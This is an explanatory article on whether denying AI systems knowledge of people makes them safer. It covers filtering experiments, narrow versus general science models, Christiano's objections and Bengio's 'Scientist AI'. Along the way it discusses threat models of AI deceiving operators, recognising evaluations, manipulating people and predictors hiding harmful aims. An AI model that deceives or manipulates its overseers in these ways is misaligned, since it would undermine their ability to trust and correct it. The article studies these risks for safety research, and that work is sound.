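| Stories of AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more and didn't require removing anything. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. After ordinary post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues reported a similar result for toxic text.

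This is evidence against exclusion as a way to shape a model's tendencies, but much weaker evidence about what a model can work out. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options, and their filter deliberately left basic knowledge of AI in place. They didn't test whether the filtered model was worse at recognising an evaluation. Leaving out people would also be a far bigger step than leaving out AI, because people appear in almost all writing.

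### Trigonometry and telescopes

Soares warns that to hide the Earth's shape from an AI permanently, a developer would have to make it unable to invent trigonometry, telescopes, or spectroscopy (using light to learn about its source). An AI that couldn't invent these would be very bad at science.

Excluding information about people from a STEM AI's training denies it facts about them but leaves its skill at building theories from sparse evidence, which is the reason for wanting the AI. If it can infer an unseen particle from a few odd measurements, it may also be able to infer something about the people who send it problems. It sees only what its developers supply, but every experiment it runs and every reply it receives gives it more evidence.

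Soares makes an exception for tasks that matter a great deal but require little inference from hints. Alignment researchers call an action that greatly improves humanity's prospects, such as preventing anyone from deploying dangerous AI, a "pivotal act". Soares allows that an AI might be narrow enough to be safe and still able to carry out a weak version of such an act, but the notes contain no example. Yudkowsky thought an AI that understood only material things could achieve something on that scale. Garrabrant thinks there is a small but not negligible chance of saving the world with systems that don't model people. In the *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky was more hopeful that research ability itself could be narrow.

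### Narrow models and general ones

Narrow systems can do important scientific work. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any human expert could, and Shah cites it as proof that AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people. Shah still thinks a general scientific reasoner is unlikely to be trained this way, because learning to reason from human text is much easier than rediscovering reasoning through a process like evolution.

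General models are now catching up with specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the results. For the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a success rate of 19%, although in a separate experiment.

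On MotifBench, a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. In another laboratory test, the GPT-6 models redesigned the binding regions of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to their targets.

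These results weaken the case that a developer has to train a model narrowly for it to do excellent science, but they don't show that knowledge of people is useful for designing proteins. OpenAI describes the models as drawing on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, which a STEM AI could also learn. The STEM AI would be unable to take instructions in ordinary language, though, while biologists can use such instructions to control GPT-6's designs.

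OpenAI has also built specialised models from general ones. *Accelerating life sciences research* describes a protein model that OpenAI initialised from a smaller version of GPT-4o to make use of the knowledge already in GPT models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tuned a later model, GPT-Rosalind, for tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and it outperformed GPT-5.4 in the company's own chemistry and biology tests. Specialising a model is therefore still commercially worthwhile, but a model tuned for a narrow use can keep its broad knowledge. The protection that Yudkowsky and Hubinger wanted comes only from narrowing the knowledge itself.

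### Whether developers would accept the loss

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI on human feedback, commented on the Arbital page that the behaviorist genie seemed too improbable to be worth much thought yet. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the world or a group that had taken it over was very well coordinated.

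The evidence since then mostly supports him. Leading companies sell general assistants and agents, and an AI that knows nothing about people can't answer an email. A company that adopted the limit alone would lose customers to its rivals, whose systems would be as dangerous as before. The limit is more plausible for a system that does one kind of work, where customers wouldn't miss the excluded knowledge. For example, a company selling a proof-checking tool could train it without novels and give up little.

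Christiano also doubted that the limit would make AI much safer. He argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a strong objection to relying on ignorance alone, but a weaker one to using ignorance as one precaution among several, because an AI with a hidden flaw does less damage if it is also bad at manipulation.

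### Broad knowledge without aims

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions narrowing an AI's knowledge as one way to reduce risk, but its main proposal is to limit an AI's goals without limiting its knowledge. The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world but pursue no goals in it. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of less trustworthy agents.

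In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who work with Bengio at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, argue that broad knowledge is tolerable in such a system. They say agency depends on what a system is able to do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. They restrict the first two and leave intelligence unlimited. They compare the system to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall regardless of whether someone is sleeping under the tree. Such a system could understand deception perfectly and still have no reason to deceive anyone. In Soares's terms, this approach tries to make the inconvenient fact false, since an AI with no aims gains nothing by deceiving its operators.

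The design has three main parts:

- Developers rewrite the training text so that it records who claimed what. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model might come to repeat them, while this one would learn more about the people making them.
- Training rewards accurate predictions and ignores whatever happens in the world as a result of them, so the system can't learn to steer events.
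- A generator proposes explanations and arguments, and a separate estimator judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral.

The rewritten text would presumably also make it hard to give the system false beliefs. The system would treat the flat-Earth tracts in Soares's example as evidence about the people who wrote them, so developers who choose this design largely give up implanted beliefs as a safeguard.

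Predictions can cause problems even when the predictor has no goals. An election forecast may change how people vote, and a system that accounts for this could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore train the estimator on hypothetical questions, such as how probable an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. Ensuring that it answers these accurately is still an open problem.

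In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite its safeguards. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training pushes it to do so. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* similarly argues that predictors with their own aims make up an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors.

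The result depends on its assumptions about training. Hubinger had also questioned in 2020 whether predicting and planning stay separate in a system meant only to model the world. To predict the best action for somebody in a given situation, such a system may have to search for that action itself.

If a system's knowledge is unrestricted, people can still misuse it. A person could ask a Scientist AI how an expert chemist would make a dangerous drug. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access will need restrictions and regulation, and suggest blocking questions from the public about what agents would do. Another copy of the system would estimate how much harm an answer might cause.

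Scientist AI has a different commercial drawback from STEM AI. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Wiblin, who interviewed him, said the main practical objection until recently was that the world wants agents and a Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio has since extended the design so that the predictor can serve as the core of a capable agent, with goals supplied from outside and actions subject to checks. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice. They also think the system may arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.
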